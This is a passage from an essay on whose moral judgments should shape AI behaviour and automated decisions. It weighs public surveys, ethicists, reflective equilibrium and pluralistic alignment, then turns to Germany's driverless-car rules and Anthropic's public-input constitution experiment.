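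Experience seems most valuable for establishing the facts. The widow on the ward knows better than any survey panel what her meals mean to her, and a nurse knows what usually happens to patients who stop eating. Neither can work out from this alone how much the widow's freedom should count against her health. Still, when a decision mainly concerns one person, as the one about the widow's lunch does, that person has a claim to make it even if she isn't wise.

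### Ethicists

Participants in Freedman and colleagues' main study spent an average of seven minutes on the survey. If moral questions are difficult, it seems odd to leave them to people who have spent so little time on them. In a 1972 essay, *Moral Experts*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and who has time to gather the facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. The "expertise defence" applies this idea to intuitions. On this view, evidence that ordinary people's intuitions are unreliable doesn't count against philosophers' intuitions, which their training should make better.

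Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the defence in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave philosophers and others pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. People tend to judge diverting a trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing a man in front of one. The order doesn't matter morally, so an expert should be able to ignore it. The philosophers' judgments shifted with order about as much as other people's did, and order also affected which general principles they endorsed later. In a 2015 follow-up, the effects persisted among philosophers who claimed expertise on such cases, and telling participants to take time to reflect didn't remove the effects.

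This is strong evidence against trusting philosophers' quick verdicts on trolley problems, but weaker evidence against asking them for help. We still consult doctors, who are also prone to framing effects. A philosopher may be no better than anyone else at judging a case in half a minute, but better at noticing that a policy is inconsistent or that an argument would also support clearly false conclusions.

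Ethicists also disagree, which is a more practical problem. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents supported each of the main theories of ethics. A hospital that asks a panel of ethicists who should get the kidney will therefore have to decide which ones to invite and how to combine their answers. It can at least ask them for their reasons, which online surveys rarely collect.

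### People's views after reflection

Another option is to follow the considered judgments people would reach. Rawls later called the process of adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other "reflective equilibrium". Someone who wants to put heavy drinkers last might find that their only reason is the principle that people should bear the consequences of their own bad choices. If they wouldn't apply it to a patient injured while skiing, they have to give up either the judgment or the principle.

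Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) adapt this to policy in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice*. They start with surveys such as the Moral Machine, then look for coherence between public attitudes, people's behaviour and competing ethical principles. Public attitudes carry more weight on issues where reasonable people disagree than on issues where there is an ethical consensus. A widespread preference for saving rich people would fail the test of coherence, because hardly any serious moral theory supports it.

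This seems to me the most sensible way to use a survey, but it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the process, because they decide which principles are serious and which disagreements are reasonable.

Reflection can also lead people to conclusions that most of us would reject. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum also notes that the result may depend on whether people reflect alone or in groups, since members of a group can talk each other into mistakes. Most people never go through this process, so a machine that claims to follow their reflective views is following somebody's prediction of those views, which they can't easily check.

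### Fair agreement without a single standard

We may not need to settle whose moral views are best. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection. He considers looking for values that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights; asking what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society; and using democratic procedures.

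In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) propose goals for language models based on a similar idea. A model could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook when a user asks for it, or try to give each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

This approach works well for giving advice. A doctor who asked about two patients could learn that most people would choose the younger one, that a large minority would flip a coin, and why. Dickerson and colleagues recommend showing several plausible options, with estimates of how common each view is.

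It suits decisions less well, because only one patient can get the kidney. Somebody has to turn the range of answers into a choice, which raises all of Baum's questions again. People will probably also disagree about what is fair. Someone who thinks every patient should have an equal chance, for example, will object to a compromise between several ways of ranking them.

### Intuitions that may deserve no weight

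Singer rejects an assumption that most of these proposals share, that people's intuitions count for something. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he discusses brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene and others, which showed more activity in areas linked to emotion when people considered pushing a man off a bridge than when they considered diverting a trolley. Singer argues that our ancestors could kill each other only at close quarters, so evolution gave us a horror of doing that but not of diverting a trolley. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago, so we should discard the intuition instead of building a theory around it.

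On this view, a survey of moral intuitions could largely measure the effects of evolutionary history and local custom. For example, people are reluctant to give kidneys to heavy drinkers. Heavy drinking is a reason to prefer another patient if it makes the transplant likely to fail. But if people simply want to punish drinkers, Singer would presumably disregard that preference, however many people shared it.

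Intuitionists reply that ethics has to start somewhere. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that the moral convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of science. A scientist can throw out a faulty reading, but only by relying on other readings. Singer's view needs a starting point too, such as the belief that five deaths are worse than one. He accepts this, but thinks such beliefs come from reason and are harder to explain away. Kahane, among others, doubts that these beliefs are so easy to separate from other intuitions, because evolution could also explain why we think pain is bad.

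I think the intuitionists win the general argument, since nobody can do ethics without trusting some judgments. But Singer's challenge is still useful in particular cases. If we can explain why people would have an intuition whether or not it was true, the fact that millions share it adds very little evidence for it.

Animals are the clearest example. Humans have an interest in believing that animals matter less, since most of us eat them, and animals don't get a vote. Robots already manage some livestock on farms, and Baum says that if such a robot learns its values only from people, it may continue cruel practices. It could even make them worse if the indifference of managers replaces the sympathy of the workers who used to handle the animals.

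The low value people place on animals may also depend on age. Matti Wilks, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked people to choose between saving humans and saving animals. Nearly all the adults would save one human over a hundred dogs, while most of the children, aged five to nine, would save several dogs over one human. Adults may have learned something true about the value of human life, or they may have absorbed a prejudice. Either way, leaving children out of a survey affects its result.

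Giving animals standing would be hard in practice. They can't rank policies, so people would have to vote on their behalf, and might use those votes to promote their own opinions. A simpler solution is to give the robot a fixed rule against causing animals severe pain. The rule would apply even if most people disagreed with it, as protections for human minorities already do.

### Whether a car may weigh age

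In 2017, a German ethics commission banned driverless cars from using age, sex, or physical or mental condition to choose between potential victims, though it allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries in general. The commission was closer to a panel of experts than to a public vote. A former constitutional judge chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers and engineers. Its reasoning reflects German constitutional law, which gives every human life equal dignity. Germany's parliament followed in 2021 with a law on autonomous driving, which forbids a car's system from weighing lives by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one person or another.

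Most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it, although the Moral Machine results seem at first to count against the rule. The public's verdict therefore depends on how it is measured.

Ethicists could defend or oppose a rule that favours the young. It discriminates against the old, but not quite as a racist rule discriminates, since everyone who lives long enough benefits from it when young and loses out when old. The young also have more years to lose, which would matter to Singer. Savulescu and colleagues' method would probably treat the preference for the young as a serious candidate for policy, unlike the preference for people of high status. Gabriel's suggestion that we imagine not knowing our position doesn't settle the matter, because someone who didn't know their age might want to maximise their expected years of life, or might refuse to risk being a pensioner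 whom cars are programmed to hit.

Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and several nearby countries, gives children extra priority and directs kidneys from donors over 65 mainly to patients over 65. Germany therefore allows age as a factor in allocating kidneys, although it forbids self-driving cars from using it. These positions may be consistent, because doctors know their patients' ages, which have some bearing on how long a kidney will be useful, and have time to check the facts. A car would have to guess a person's age from a camera image in a fraction of a second.

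For that reason, I think the German rule is right for cars, even if age can matter morally. A rule against weighing age does little harm if cars rarely face such choices and would often guess wrong. It also spares older people from knowing that every passing car is programmed to rank them lower. These reasons hold regardless of how many people chose to save the younger victim.

### A thousand Americans and a chatbot's rules

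Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles for how they should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write one. Anthropic (2023) describes the participants as a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults. They proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, an online platform.

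Polis groups participants by how they vote and looks for statements that have support in every group. One way it does this is by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A rule supported by 40% of one group and 70% of the other scores 0.28 (0.40 × 0.70). A rule supported by 54% of each group scores 0.29, so it ranks higher, even though its average support is lower (54% versus 55%). Multiplication rewards agreement across groups, which reduces the risk that one group imposes its views on the other. It also tends to leave out divisive questions, including ones on which a chatbot most needs guidance.

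Only about half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, according to the Ben's Bites newsletter article *What if normal people define the rules for AI*. The public's rules more often described good behaviour to promote than bad behaviour to avoid. The organisers dropped some statements because they lacked consensus or seemed problematic, so the public didn't have the final say.

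*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The publicly guided model showed less social bias and did about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Public involvement therefore needn't make a model worse, which is encouraging, but these results don't show that the model gave the moral answers wanted by the thousand people who wrote its constitution.

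The experiment's answers to Baum's questions are also easy to criticise. People all over the world use Claude, but only Americans had standing. The vote measured quick reactions to short statements, with little of the reflection Rawls had in mind. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the work "necessarily imperfect" and expresses hope that other communities will build on it.

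They have done so only to a limited extent. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In a related project in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers on contested subjects, compared their views with its own rulebook and changed some of the rulebook's wording. In both cases the company decided which suggestions to accept.

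Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it as an 84-page document that explains the reasons for Claude's values and is addressed mainly to Claude (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). In the credits of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic staff, several Claude models and "many other contributors", and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but don't mention a public panel.

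A long document that explains how to balance conflicting values needs consistent authors, and a thousand strangers voting on single sentences would struggle to write one. But the public could still review a draft or vote on the most contested parts.

Critics object that companies shouldn't settle some of these questions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses the American military's use of Claude to help identify targets. It credits Anthropic with resisting the government more than any other major AI company, but argues that such decisions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. Austin (2026) makes a similar complaint about the whole industry in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, and wants any system of governance to be representative, transparent and accountable.

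Governments can't easily take over writing the rules, at least in the United States. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of these documents would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An elected government also may not want the values that its citizens, or users in other countries, would choose.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly to consider how fast AI should advance. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. Such an assembly could also discuss what rules models should follow. Its members would have time to hear evidence and argue, so it would combine public standing with some of the benefits of reflection. Somebody would still have to decide how to allocate the seats. If seats were allocated by population,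 India and China together would have about a third of them, and if every country had the same number, Iceland would have as many as India.
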